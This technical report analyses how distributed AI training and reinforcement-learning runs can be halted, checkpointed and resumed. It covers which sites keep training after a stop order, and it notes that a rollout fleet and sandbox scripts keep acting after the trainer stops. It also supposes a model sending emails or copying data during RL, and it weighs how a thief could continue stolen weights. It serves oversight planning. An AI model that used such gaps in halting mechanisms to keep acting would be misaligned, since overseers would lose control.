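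With the original DiLoCo, a missing site doesn't affect the others until the next exchange. At 20 seconds a step, they could train for up to 33 minutes if exchanges happen every 100 steps, or nearly three hours if they happen every 500. They would then wait for the missing site unless the software could average the results without it. The 2023 paper reports that DiLoCo is robust to the loss of computing resources, which suggests that its outer update can leave a site out. Streaming DiLoCo requires every site to take part in every exchange. A missing site would also hold up the others sooner, because each fragment is exchanged at a different time. With two fragments and 100 steps between exchanges of the same fragment, an exchange begins every 50 steps, or about every 17 minutes.

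Decoupled DiLoCo lets training continue without waiting for every group of chips. Each group, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model, while a central program called the syncer holds the shared version. In Google's tests, the syncer updated one of the model's 24 fragments at each step. It needed a response from only one learner, though it allowed a short extra time for slower ones. The syncer leaves absent learners out of the average, and the others continue training. Google simulated failures on up to 2.4 million chips but used only thousands of physical chips. With 1.2 million simulated chips and eight learners, effective training time was 88%, compared with 58% for a conventional job that could continue on fewer chips after a failure.

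These tests covered the loss of learners, but shutting down a whole site could also remove part of the syncer. Google splits the syncer into one part per learner and runs the parts on ordinary processors. Its bandwidth calculations assume that data centers exchange data in a ring, which suggests that each part runs near its learner. Google's paper describes the parts as remaining available when a learner fails, so it gives no evidence of what happens if a part is lost.

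Stopping the syncer would not stop the learners. In the published algorithm, a learner never waits for the syncer, so it would keep training its own copy of the model, which would gradually drift away from the others. To halt the run, an operator has to stop every learner. The operator may be able to do this from the center by having the syncer send a step count past the planned end, because learners use that count to determine when training is complete. This would work only if the message reached every site.

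### Which sites hold the whole model?

Each replica in Meta's elastic design has a full copy of the training state, so every building has at least one copy in memory. Llama 3's training job split its optimizer state across all the chips. If a job like that spanned several buildings, no building would have all of the optimizer state. If one building dropped out, the others would need a stored checkpoint to resume.

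Every site in a DiLoCo run has a complete copy of the model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a later study of the method, recommends training each copy on chips in one place. The copies differ slightly between exchanges because each site trains on different data, but training could continue from any of them. In the original and streaming versions, each site also keeps the starting weights and the outer momentum, so it has everything it needs to continue alone. It stores five numbers per weight, compared with three in ordinary training. Finding and destroying copies at several sites is harder than stopping the chips.

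### Saving a checkpoint across sites

A synchronous job can save after any step. In the original DiLoCo, a convenient time to save is just after each exchange, when all sites have the same weights. The sites' AdamW averages still differ, so an exact restart needs files from every site.

With Decoupled DiLoCo, no such moment exists, because learners run at different speeds and some updates are always in transit between sites. If each site saved whenever it liked, one checkpoint could include an update that, according to another site's checkpoint, had not yet been sent. The developer would then have to go back through older checkpoints until it found a matching set, possibly all the way to the start of the run.

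Google avoids this with a version of the Chandy–Lamport algorithm, a 1985 method for recording the state of a system whose parts have no common clock:

1. At a scheduled step, the syncer records the shared weights and the outer optimizer's state and continues working.
2. Its next message to each learner carries a step number that acts as a marker. A learner that receives the marker saves its own weights and optimizer state.
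3. The learner's next message to the syncer returns the marker, confirming that it has taken its snapshot.
4. The syncer also records any messages that the learner sent before its own snapshot but that arrived after the syncer's.
5. Once every marker is back, the syncer writes its part of the checkpoint to storage. After a restart, it replays the recorded messages.

If a site halts before it returns the marker, the syncer leaves that site out so the checkpoint can still finish. After a restart, the missing learner copies its state from a working one.

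In a graceful halt of the whole run, the sites therefore have to keep communicating until the snapshot is complete. With eight learners and two trillion weights, the full snapshot would take 208 TB. Each learner would save 24 TB, as much as a whole synchronous run, and the shared weights and outer momentum would add 16 TB. A developer that didn't need an exact restart could continue from one learner's files.

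### What a returning site throws away

A replica that returns to Meta's elastic job loses only an unfinished step and the time it was absent. A Decoupled DiLoCo learner resumes from its old weights after a brief absence. As the syncer sends each updated fragment, the learner overwrites its own version and loses any local progress on that fragment that the syncer had not collected. With each fragment exchanged every 24 steps, the loss is at most about 24 steps of one site's work, or eight minutes at 20 seconds a step.

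After a longer absence, the learner copies the weights and optimizer state from a working learner, which continues training. The returning learner stores the updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards. Google limits the transfer to 24 of the syncer's steps, because the copied state would otherwise be too old. For a 12-billion-weight model, the state is 144 GB and takes about four minutes to cross a 5 Gbit/s link. For two trillion weights, the state is 24 TB and would take almost 11 hours on that link. To finish within 24 steps of 20 seconds, the link would need 400 Gbit/s, over 20 times what the four-bit exchanges need. If the transfer exceeds the limit, the other sites have to wait, so at frontier scale it could be harder to bring a site back than to run without it.

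### An order that reaches one site or one country

The table assumes four equal sites, one of which halts and stays off.

| Arrangement | What the other three do | Speed before the developer intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, rigid | Stop within about a step | 0% |
| Synchronous, elastic replicas | Stall for a few minutes, then continue | 75% |
| Streaming DiLoCo | Train until the next exchange, then wait | 0% after the wait begins |
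| Decoupled DiLoCo | Continue, if the syncer survives | 75% |

The zeros are temporary if the developer wants to continue. It can relaunch the job on three sites, as long as they can read a recent checkpoint or still have the state in memory. An order to one site would then achieve a delay of minutes or hours, followed by slower training. If the remaining sites have a share s of the original computing power and the run had t days left, it now needs about:

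t / s

If a run across four equal sites had 30 days left and one site stopped, the other three would need 40 days to finish. If an order stopped three sites in one country, a single remaining site abroad would need 120 days, and it would already have the complete model under Meta's elastic design or any version of DiLoCo. Sites can also differ in capacity. In Google's 12-billion-weight test, three of the eight learners were in the West and one was in the Midwest, so halting the West would have left 63% of the speed and halting the Midwest 88%.

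The developer could also replace the lost computing power. Decoupled DiLoCo lets new learners join during a run. In one of Google's tests, doubling the number of learners for part of the run cut training time by a quarter, with little change in the results. In another test, the learners used two generations of Google's chips, and the slowest ran 18% behind the fastest. The model still did about as well as when every learner waited for the others, so a replacement site wouldn't need identical hardware.

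All the sites that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI named in these accounts are in the United States, so a nationwide order would cover them all. A run like Covenant-72B, whose participants connected over the internet, could cross borders without dedicated links.

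## How do you stop a reinforcement-learning run?

A reinforcement-learning run consists of several programs on separate sets of machines, and some can keep running after others stop. The model may also be running commands or searching the web when someone orders a halt, whereas in pre-training it only reads text. The operator therefore has to decide which part to stop first.

### The parts of the run

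In reinforcement learning, engineers call each of the model's attempts at a task a rollout. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week campaign in which Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, produced more than 100 million rollouts. The system had five main parts:

- **Rollout fleet:** up to 8,576 GPUs that held the current weights and generated the model's text and commands.
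- **Environments:** sandboxes, which are isolated workspaces where the model can run commands. Each sandbox keeps its files and running programs from one turn to the next.
- **Graders:** automatic checks, such as software tests, and for some tasks a separate judge model that could overrule a pass.
- **Trainer fleet:** up to 1,920 GPUs that turned scored rollouts into weight updates.
- **Control program:** software that started rollouts, assembled finished ones into batches and coordinated the delivery of new weights.

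*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller system with the same structure, which the company Prime Intellect used to train a 106-billion-weight model. More than 4,000 sandboxes ran at once to test the model's code. In software-engineering tasks, the model could take up to 200 turns per rollout.

Most of the computing power goes to rollouts because the model generates its answers one token at a time. An answer to a hard reasoning problem can take 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier Prime Intellect run used about 4.5 times as much computation for rollouts as for training. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) cites measurements of how long each stage took for Moonshot AI's trillion-weight Kimi K2.

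| Run | Training | Rollouts | Rollout share |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 1 unit of computation | 4.5 units | 82% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 128 GPUs | 352 GPUs | 73% |
| Beam | 1,920 GPUs | 8,576 GPUs | 82% |
| Kimi K2 | 23 minutes per step | 3.4 hours per step | 87% |

The shares measure different things (computation, GPUs and time), but in all four runs rollouts took up most of the resources.

### Alternating and asynchronous runs

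The simpler kind of run alternates between generating rollouts and training. The rollout fleet completes a batch with fixed weights, the trainer updates the weights, and every machine in the fleet loads them before the next batch begins. Stopping just after the new weights are loaded loses no rollouts because none are in progress. However, that moment comes only once per step, and a step took 3.9 hours for Kimi K2, compared with about 20 seconds in a pre-training run.

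In an asynchronous run, the trainer works on finished rollouts while the fleet generates more, often with slightly older weights. In INTELLECT-3, a new request replaces each group of rollouts as soon as the group finishes, which keeps the number in progress constant. When new weights are ready, the fleet pauses, loads them and continues the unfinished rollouts, so a single rollout can contain text from several versions of the model.

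Senghaas and colleagues credit the systems AReaL and PipelineRL with popularizing this method. According to *Relax* (2026), AReaL made training up to 2.77 times faster. In *PipelineRL*'s (2025) tests, changing the weights during generation kept rollouts closer to the current model's behaviour than conventional training with a delay did. INTELLECT-3 took about 1,500 seconds per training step and would have taken more than twice as long without these updates.

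Training on rollouts from only slightly older weights does little harm. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rollouts up to four steps out of date improved scores as much as a synchronous run did. The INTELLECT-3 training run discarded any rollout that spanned more than eight versions of the weights. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a stricter limit of one step.

An asynchronous run always has rollouts in progress. To stop it, the operator has to wait for them, save them or discard them.

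### Sending new weights to the rollout fleet

The trainer has to send the whole model, or at least the changes to it, after almost every step. This can be quick inside one cluster. *TENT* (2026), a paper on data transfer, reports that Moonshot's Checkpoint Engine updated trillion-weight models across hundreds of GPUs within tens of seconds. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes sending about 260 GB after every step. The network could deliver this to a receiving machine in 0.7 seconds, but most of the delay came from gathering, converting and loading the weights.

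Transfers between distant machines take much longer. INTELLECT-2 took 14 minutes on average to send 62 GB to volunteers' machines over the internet. For a trillion-weight model and two separate clusters, *NeMo-DCR* estimates 87.5 minutes with its reference method and 2.5 to 5 minutes with its own compression method.

If the operator shuts down the rollout fleet during a synchronous weight transfer, the trainer may never reach its next save. In the synchronous updates that *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes, both fleets pause until the slowest rollout machine has installed the new weights, so the trainer may keep waiting for the missing machines. The usual communication software can't drop a missing member, so one rollout failure can force the whole job to restart from a checkpoint, according to *Laminar* (2025). The trainer can avoid this problem by saving its state before each transfer.

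In Beam's looser arrangement, rollout servers copied new weights directly from the trainer's memory, verified them and switched over at different times. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach in which each rollout program finishes its current small batch before loading new weights.

### What has to be saved

A reinforcement-learning checkpoint has to cover more than the trainer, because the rollout fleet is usually ahead of it.

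| What to save | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, optimizer state and step counters | The trainer goes back to an older checkpoint |
| Rollout buffer (finished and scored rollouts waiting for the trainer) | The fleet has to generate them again |
| Position in the list of tasks | The run may skip or repeat tasks |
| Unfinished rollouts and their environments | The fleet has to start them again |
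| Random seeds | The run can continue, but nobody can reproduce its choices exactly |

Beam's checkpoints held the model, the optimizer state, the counters and the position in the task data. After a trainer failure, the system restored all of these together and could discard and regenerate any work done after the checkpoint. It did not try to reproduce the lost rollouts exactly.

Each rollout in the buffer needs a label for the weight version that produced it and, usually, the probability the model gave each token. The trainer uses both to correct for differences between the old and current weights. Age limits on rollouts count weight versions, not hours, so a buffer saved with its matching checkpoint is still only a version or two behind the trainer after a month's pause.

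Seeds are the least important item for continuing a run. In INTELLECT-2, each machine picked its tasks using this rule:

seed = machine address × step + number of submissions for this step

Anyone could recompute the seed and check that a volunteer hadn't picked easy tasks. Restoring the seed recovers the choice of tasks but not necessarily the same answers, because GPUs do not always produce exactly the same results twice.

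Because each step takes so long, developers need to save after fewer steps than in pre-training. Meta saved every 100 steps in its pre-training system, but 100 INTELLECT-3 steps would take almost 42 hours. Saving after every step is practical. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from Nvidia, describes reducing the time that a checkpoint blocks training from 60 seconds to less than one. With a save after every 1,500-second step, that cuts the overhead from 4% to less than 0.1%.

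### What an abrupt stop loses

Even if the trainer saves its state just before an abrupt stop, the run still loses its unfinished rollouts. The number in progress is:

rollouts in progress = rollouts started per second × average duration

INTELLECT-3 trained on 256 tasks per step with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 rollouts every 1,500 seconds, about 2.7 a second. Senghaas and colleagues don't report how long rollouts lasted. If, for example, 90% took ten minutes and 10% took three hours, the average would be 27 minutes (1,620 seconds), and about 4,400 rollouts would be in progress at any moment.

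About 2,950 of these would be three-hour rollouts. Only a tenth of the rollouts that start are this long, but each takes 18 times as long as a short one. A stop at a random moment catches rollouts halfway through on average, so it destroys about 90 minutes of work on each long rollout and five minutes on each short one. The average across all rollouts in progress is 62 minutes, and the long rollouts account for 97% of the lost work.

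If the rollout fleet divides its time evenly among all unfinished rollouts, the loss is:

GPU-hours lost = GPUs in the rollout fleet × average hours of work per unfinished rollout

| Mix of rollouts | Average work lost per rollout | INTELLECT-3's 352 GPUs | Beam's 8,576 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take ten minutes | 5 minutes | 29 GPU-hours | 710 GPU-hours |
| 90% take ten minutes, 10% take three hours | 62 minutes | 360 GPU-hours | 8,800 GPU-hours |
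| All take three hours | 90 minutes | 530 GPU-hours | 12,900 GPU-hours |

At $2 per GPU-hour, Beam's fleet would lose about $18,000 of work with the mixed tasks. The true figure would probably be lower, because a rollout uses little GPU time while it waits for a software test to finish. Repeating the long rollouts would still take three hours, no matter how many GPUs the developer added.

*Laminar* reports that some rollouts take hours and that a machine failure normally destroys all unfinished rollouts on that machine. The run also loses any training steps taken since the trainer's last checkpoint, and perhaps the rollouts used for them.

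Developers can avoid much of this loss for text-only rollouts by saving their text, which is nearly all the run needs to continue them. Storing a 65,536-token rollout, the longest INTELLECT-3 allowed, takes about half a megabyte at eight bytes for each token and its probability. All 4,400 rollouts would fit in 2.3 GB, far less than a checkpoint of the model. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a system that already pauses unfinished rollouts during each weight update and continues them from the same point, and Beam routinely reprocesses a rollout's earlier text after the model's weights change. To halt a run, developers would only have to write that text to storage as well.

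A rollout that uses tools also depends on its environment. If the model has spent two hours installing software and editing files and the sandbox is then lost, the text still records what the model did, but the files no longer exist. The developer therefore needs a snapshot of the sandbox's disk, and of its memory if programs are running. If each of the 2,950 long rollouts had 1 GB to save, the snapshots would take up about 3 TB. A snapshot may still fail to restore the work if the environment includes an outside website or a live network connection, since the site may have changed or the connection may have closed in the meantime.

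### Why stopping the trainer doesn't stop the model

The rollout fleet has its own full copy of the weights, so it can continue to generate text and use tools after the trainer halts. INTELLECT-3's rollout machines run standard software for serving models, so this activity can resemble ordinary inference. The model stops improving because the fleet receives no new weights, but it remains as capable as it was after the last update.

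Most systems limit how far the rollout fleet can run ahead of the trainer. Beam's control program starts fewer new rollouts when the trainer slows down, so the fleet would eventually run out of work if the trainer stopped. Rollouts that have already started can continue until they finish, which could take hours. In INTELLECT-2, machines repeatedly checked a server for the step that still needed rollouts and then worked on that step. These machines belonged to volunteers and ran their rollout software separately from the trainer, so halting the trainer, or sending an order only to its site, would not directly stop them.

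Sandboxes can also keep running after the GPU job stops, and so can any script the model has already started in them. Senghaas and colleagues managed their GPU machines with Slurm but ran their sandboxes on Kubernetes, so cancelling the Slurm job would not by itself delete the sandboxes. *ClawGym II* (2026) likewise describes sandboxes on remote machines. An operator has to stop such sandboxes separately or cut off their network access.

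### Which part to stop first

**The operator can stop rollouts first and let those in progress finish.** The control program starts no new rollouts and waits for the current ones, and the trainer uses or saves the results. This loses no work, but in the mixed example it takes up to three hours. The machines also run out of rollouts at different times. If the operator can't give them other work, INTELLECT-3's 352 GPUs would spend about 690 GPU-hours idle, almost twice as many as discarding the unfinished rollouts would waste. A short wait saves little work, because almost all of it is in the long rollouts.

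One way to stop the run is to cut off the rollouts first. The operator ends generation and disconnects the tools, and the trainer finishes its current step and saves a checkpoint. Unfinished rollouts are lost unless the developer has saved them. The model stops acting almost immediately, and OpenAI's 35-second figure for halting model output refers to this kind of stop. The trainer soon runs out of data, so training ends even if the operator does nothing more.

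If you stop the trainer first, it saves a clean checkpoint, but the model continues to act until someone stops the rollout fleet. Unless the system saves the finished rollouts for later use, the fleet may waste hours producing them.

Abruptly stopping generation and training at the same time loses the unfinished rollouts, any unsaved buffer and all training since the last checkpoint. Scripts can also keep running in sandboxes on other machines. A coordinated stop avoids most of these losses by pausing generation, saving the trainer's state, the buffer and the unfinished rollouts together, and then shutting everything down.

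| Order | What the run loses | What keeps running | When the model stops acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts first, let them finish | Nothing, but machines stand idle | Model, tools and trainer | After the longest rollout, perhaps hours |
| Rollouts first, cut them off | Unfinished rollouts, unless saved | Trainer, until its data runs out | Within seconds or minutes |
| Trainer first | Little at first, then any rollouts nobody saves | Model and tools | When the rollout fleet stops |
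| Both at once, abruptly | Unfinished rollouts, unsaved buffer, recent training | Possibly scripts in remote sandboxes | Immediately |

For a routine pause, a coordinated save is best if the system supports it. If the developer is worried about what the model is doing, cutting off the rollouts and tools first is clearly better. Stopping the trainer can wait a few minutes, because it only does arithmetic on rollouts that already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning in 2026 over worries about what their models were doing.

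The graders should stop after the rollouts. In one of Beam's configurations, if the judge model didn't respond after repeated tries, the system marked the rollout as failed. This sensibly prevents unreviewed successes from earning a reward, but if the operator shut down the judge while the trainer was still running, good rollouts could reach the trainer as failures. INTELLECT-3 instead left an answer out of training when its sandbox failed.

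Removing some of the rollout machines will not normally stop the run. Generation software and sandboxes or tools caused 92% of the reinforcement-learning software failures in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, so developers have reason to make those parts replaceable. Beam's rollout workers recover individually, but the whole job restarts if the trainer or control program fails. In *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025), replacing a rollout machine didn't slow generation, whereas restarting the whole task took more than 300 seconds. To keep a run stopped, the operator also has to turn off this recovery software.

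### What a checkpoint can't undo

Restoring an older checkpoint removes what the model learned from later rollouts, but it doesn't undo anything those rollouts did outside the run. If the model sent an email, changed a file on another company's server or copied data to a website, the effects would remain.

Deleting a sandbox undoes only the changes inside it, but some training tasks need access to the outside world. For example, INTELLECT-3's web-research tasks let the model send queries to a commercial search service and open web pages. These actions are mostly harmless, but they leave entries in other companies' records. Senghaas and colleagues' sandboxes have adjustable network limits, which can prevent some outside actions.

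A restart can repeat an action outside the training system. The restored control program returns to its old position in the task list, so it may assign the same task again. If the first attempt placed an order with an outside shop, the second could place another. The model may also act differently the second time, so the developer can't assume the two rollouts match.

The developer therefore needs a record of the model's outside actions that stays intact when the run is rolled back to a checkpoint. Staff can use that record to contact the people affected, cancel orders or change stolen passwords, and the control program can use it to avoid repeating a completed action. An operator who suspects a model has done harm should save the logs and take snapshots of the sandboxes before deleting them, because the sandboxes may hold the only copy of the scripts the model used.

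## How soon can a halted run continue, and who could continue it?

A halted run can resume in about ten minutes if its machines, software and staff are still in place. After several months the checkpoint is the same, but much of the hardware, software and staff may have changed. Someone other than the original developer could also continue the run, though missing code, chips or expertise would slow them down.

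### Restarting on the same machines

To restart a job, the scheduler assigns machines and launches a new copy of the training program on each one. The programs then reconnect to their chips and prepare the flow of data, as Google's *What happens when one machine dies* explains. They also load the checkpoint and connect to one another. Salpekar and colleagues timed these stages on clusters of up to 98,000 GPUs.

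| Stage | Time | Effect of cluster size |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler finds machines | Up to 5 minutes | Depends mainly on whether the job kept its machines |
| GPUs open connections | 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs, about 200 at 98,000 | Grows faster than the cluster |
| Programs start, check the machines and load the checkpoint | Part of the total | Little growth |
| First training step | About 200 seconds, compared with 20 for a normal step | Varies widely between restarts |
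| Whole restart | Up to about 10 minutes | Grows |

Meta can shorten the first stage by keeping the job's machines and swapping in a few reserved spares. A paused run has usually released its machines, so it has to wait for a new allocation. The first training step is slow because the programs compile code for the chips, load several batches of data in advance and set up the checkpointing software.

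Connection time grew almost twelvefold while the cluster grew sixfold. If that trend continued, 400,000 GPUs would need more than 20 minutes just to connect, but this forecast is weak because it rests on two unrepeated measurements.

Loading the checkpoint takes a modest share of the restart time. In PyTorch's tests with Llama 3 405B on 432 GPUs, it took 94 seconds from remote storage and 80 seconds from disks inside the servers. *Leto* reports an 88-second recovery on 64 GPUs, but 53 of those seconds were spent repeating lost work, which a graceful halt avoids.

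Ten minutes on 100,000 GPUs uses about 16,700 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $33,000, 20 times as much as the 30-second save in a graceful halt. If the servers were powered down, turning them back on at Slurm's default rate would add about 42 minutes, so the run could still resume in under an hour.

The interruption itself does almost no harm to the model. The weights and running averages don't change while the machines are off, so the next update is the one the run would have made anyway. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (Mitra, 2026) compared uninterrupted training with training that stopped and resumed repeatedly. A small language model that resumed from full checkpoints matched the uninterrupted one exactly. An image classifier scored 87.3% with interruptions and 88.1% without, a difference Mitra attributes to a different order of training data.

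Tying the size of the updates, η, to clock time is an avoidable mistake. Developers usually lower η gradually over a run, and a program that used clock time would keep lowering it during the pause. Meta prevents this by basing η on the number of completed steps. Mitra used small models on a single GPU, but the argument depends only on the update rule, which is the same for a large model and a pause of any length.

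### What can go wrong during a long hold

A paused run can lose its machines to other work. Marin, an open research project that publishes its training decisions, lost some of its machines while training a 32-billion-weight model. Training began on four groups of Google's TPU chips that the provider could reclaim at any time. By step 18,500 only three groups were available, and at step 21,010 the project moved to an older generation of TPUs that it could reserve.

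Some machines may also fail when the power returns, because electronic parts expand and contract as they warm and cool. Large developers don't seem to have published failure rates for clusters that stood idle for months. If 1% of the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU cluster failed their checks, the job would need 125 spare servers or a way to run on fewer machines.

Software changes are a less obvious problem. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), a manual that the project still updates, warns that checkpoints from one version of PyTorch may not load in another. A developer can guard against this by storing the complete software environment with the checkpoint. If the old software won't run on replacement hardware, the developer has to convert the checkpoint while it still has a machine that can read it.

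The data can change too. The run's saved position is useful only if the data are still in the same order. Marin shuffled its data with a formula:

p(x) = (a · x + b) mod N

Here x is the position in the run, p(x) is the block of data to read, N is the number of blocks, and a and b are fixed numbers. The software can recompute the order at any time without storing it. But if the developer deletes some documents during the pause, N changes and the same x points to different text. The resumed run would then repeat some documents and miss others. In a dataset of trillions of tokens this would probably do little harm, but it would prevent an exact continuation.

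Marin also found that stored data may not match the current code. Its engineers corrected a script that had let test questions into the training data, but the cluster still held data prepared with the old script, so the model trained on the test questions anyway.

Staff may leave or forget why they chose particular settings. Salpekar and colleagues' paper lists two of its 23 authors at other companies, which suggests that they left Meta before it was published. Even the people running a job can lose track of its settings. Marin's engineers accidentally turned off a safeguard against large updates for several thousand steps, shortly before the run became unstable.

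A small team can be enough to continue a run when the tools are good. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher kept the run going for a summer while working mostly on other projects. Google sells the chips, so it had an interest in reporting this, and a frontier run is far larger. Still, the example suggests that good records and reliable software can make up for a lot of lost staff.

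### Moving a checkpoint to different hardware

The shards that make up a checkpoint match the layout of the original job. If eight GPUs saved the files and four GPUs try to load them directly, the pieces have the wrong shapes and the program may crash. Engineers therefore reshape, or "reshard", the checkpoint.

Engineers routinely rearrange a checkpoint so that a run can continue on different hardware or with different settings. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,870 pre-training restarts at ByteDance in six months that needed this, because engineers had removed faulty machines, gained or lost GPUs, or changed settings such as the length of the training texts. ByteDance's older method used a separate job to download the checkpoint, rearrange it and upload it again, which took 31 minutes on average. Its newer system stores an index of which part of the model each file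 holds, so each GPU can fetch the parts it needs as it loads. PyTorch's checkpointing software works in a similar way.

Lian, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Checkpointing*, describe a version that converts the files only when the layout changes:

1. The software extracts the pieces of every array of weights and of the matching optimizer state.
2. It joins the pieces and removes any padding, which leaves three complete files for each array: the weights and their two running averages.
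3. It calculates which part of each array every GPU in the new job should hold.
4. Each GPU loads its part.

With the conversion, loading took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as usual. A 94-second load would become about two minutes.

The evidence that training continues normally is good but uneven. Lian and colleagues trained a 350-million-weight model on eight GPUs for 100 steps and resumed it on one, two or four. They say that the prediction error stayed within 0.02 of the original run's, but their results show differences of up to 0.08, or about 1%. The test also ended after 200 steps, when the model had barely begun to learn. BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model, was a better test because it continued smoothly on a new layout after 94,767 steps.

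A run can also move to another type of chip, because the saved state is only a set of numbers. *Hardware Agnostic Training*, a guide for Marin's training software, Levanter, explains how to switch from GPUs to TPUs in the middle of a run, which requires moving both the checkpoint and the training data. Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* reports that an earlier eight-billion-weight model moved between types of TPU hardware and remained reproducible bit for bit.

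Frontier developers would find such a move harder because engineers would have to rewrite and tune a lot of code written for one kind of chip, such as Meta's gradient exchange code. Even Marin had to reduce its batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 while it had three groups of chips, so that the batch would divide evenly.

The new cluster needs relatively few GPUs to hold the checkpoint in memory. A 24 TB checkpoint fits on 300 GPUs with 80 GB each, though training also needs working memory. Speed is the main limit, because a tenth of the original GPUs would take at least ten times as long to do the same training.

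### What a successor would need

To continue someone else's run, a successor needs the saved state, working code, training data, enough chips and people who can manage the job. The table shows what different successors would probably have.

| Successor | Saved state | Code and data | Chips | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of the whole company | Full checkpoints | Both | The same cluster, if its lease or ownership transfers | Staff who stay |
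| Rival that obtains the files | Full checkpoint or weights alone | Its own, plus any it obtains | Its own cluster | Skilled staff who are new to this run |
| Government that takes over the project | Everything the developer kept | Both | The developer's cluster or a public one | Depends on the developer's staff |
| Thief | Probably weights alone | Perhaps neither | Possibly very few | Depends on the thief |

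A thief is more likely to have only the weights than the full checkpoint, because the weights are smaller. For a model with two trillion weights, copying the 4 TB of rounded weights over a 1 Gbit/s connection would take about nine hours, while copying the 24 TB full checkpoint would take more than two days.

Data is the easiest item to replace. A model can continue training on text that its first developer never used, and researchers often do this with openly released models. Code is harder to replace because the successor needs to know how the model uses its weights. Checkpoints usually label each array with a name and shape, which reveals much of the design but not every calculation.

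The number of chips determines how long it takes to finish a halted run. Suppose someone obtained Llama 3 405B's checkpoint when the run was 60% complete. The remaining 40% would require about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Salpekar and colleagues measured 450 trillion operations per second for each GPU. At that rate, finishing would take 9.4 million GPU-hours and cost about $19 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A rival with 100,000 GPUs could finish in four days, and one with 16,384 could finish in 24 days. A thief with 1,000 GPUs would need about 13 months. A larger model would take proportionally longer.

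A successor would also inherit any problems in the run, which can be serious. Marin's 32-billion-weight model suffered sudden jumps in prediction error despite limits on the size of updates, and by step 80,000 the run was failing. The team rebuilt the optimizer state, which helped for a few thousand steps, and then tried a different optimizer, which also failed. The jumps stopped after the team added a normalization step to the model's attention, the part that weighs how relevant each earlier word is.

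Someone who received only the step-80,000 files would have had an intact checkpoint of a failing run. They might have had to repeat all of those experiments, because the files don't record what the engineers had learned. A capable successor could also make major changes to the model, as Marin did. After Marin's change, the error rose at first but recovered within about ten billion tokens, according to its retrospective, or 6.5 billion, according to an earlier post. Either figure is a tiny part of the 2.7 trillion tokens the model had already seen, so the project kept nearly all of its earlier work.

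### Continuing from the weights alone

Marin kept its optimizer state when it changed the model, but a successor with only the weights would have to rebuild this state from nothing. The optimizer's two running averages change at each step as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Starting the averages m and v at zero can make the first updates too large. AdamW corrects for the zero start, so after one step m equals g and v equals g². The update for every weight is then η · g/√g², which is +η or −η (ignoring ε). A weight with a tiny, noisy gradient therefore moves as far as one with a large, reliable gradient. In normal training, such a weight moves less because m averages out much of the noise.

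*LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on checkpointing software, warns that omitting the optimizer state from a checkpoint can cause large spikes in error or noisy updates when training resumes. The usual remedy is to start with a small learning rate and raise it as the optimizer rebuilds its running averages.

Continuing without the optimizer state doesn't seem to do lasting damage. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test with a 405-million-weight model that had already trained on 300 billion tokens. One copy continued with its optimizer state and another without it. Their errors differed slightly at first but were about the same after 40 billion more tokens.

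The paper attributes the result to how quickly old information fades. After k steps, the saved averages keep only β^k of their original weight. With the paper's values of 0.9 for β₁ and 0.95 for β₂, even the slower average keeps just 0.6% after 100 steps, or about 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. Some developers set β₂ to 0.999, and the same fading then takes about 5,100 steps, or more than a day.

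Mitra found a lasting cost, but in a harsher test, where a small language model lost its optimizer state at every interruption. Its final perplexity was 3% worse with frequent short gaps and about 1% worse with long ones. A successor would lose the state only once, so the 405-million-weight test, which had a single loss, is the closer comparison. That model was also small, however, and large runs can be less stable, as Marin discovered.

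The successor also has to choose the learning rate η without knowing the original schedule. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) reports experiments on continuing to train a model that had already trained on eight trillion tokens. Raising η from a low starting point made the results worse, and the best choice was to keep lowering it from its final value. A warm-up would therefore help with the missing optimizer averages but might harm the model. The successor can settle whether to use one with short trial runs, which take far less compute than repeating the training.

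### How quickly a saved run loses value

Keeping a checkpoint is cheap. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, 24 TB costs $480 a month to store. But its value falls as researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computation. If f is the share of the run already completed, r the yearly improvement in efficiency and t the length of the pause in years, the cost of redoing the saved work is:

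cost = f / rᵗ

If methods became three times as efficient each year, redoing 60% of a run one year later would take 0.6 / 3 = 20% of the original run's computation.

Estimates of r differ widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) found that the computation needed to match an early image classifier had halved every 16 months, about a 1.7-fold improvement a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimated a halving every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, or about a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year. The rate may have changed since then.

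| Length of the pause | Cost of redoing 60% at 1.7 times a year | At 3 times a year | At 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 59% | 58% | 57% |
| 3 months | 53% | 46% | 40% |
| 1 year | 35% | 20% | 12% |
| 2 years | 21% | 7% | 2% |

A checkpoint loses little value during a pause of a few weeks, but after two years the developer could replace it using between 2% and 21% of the original run's computation.

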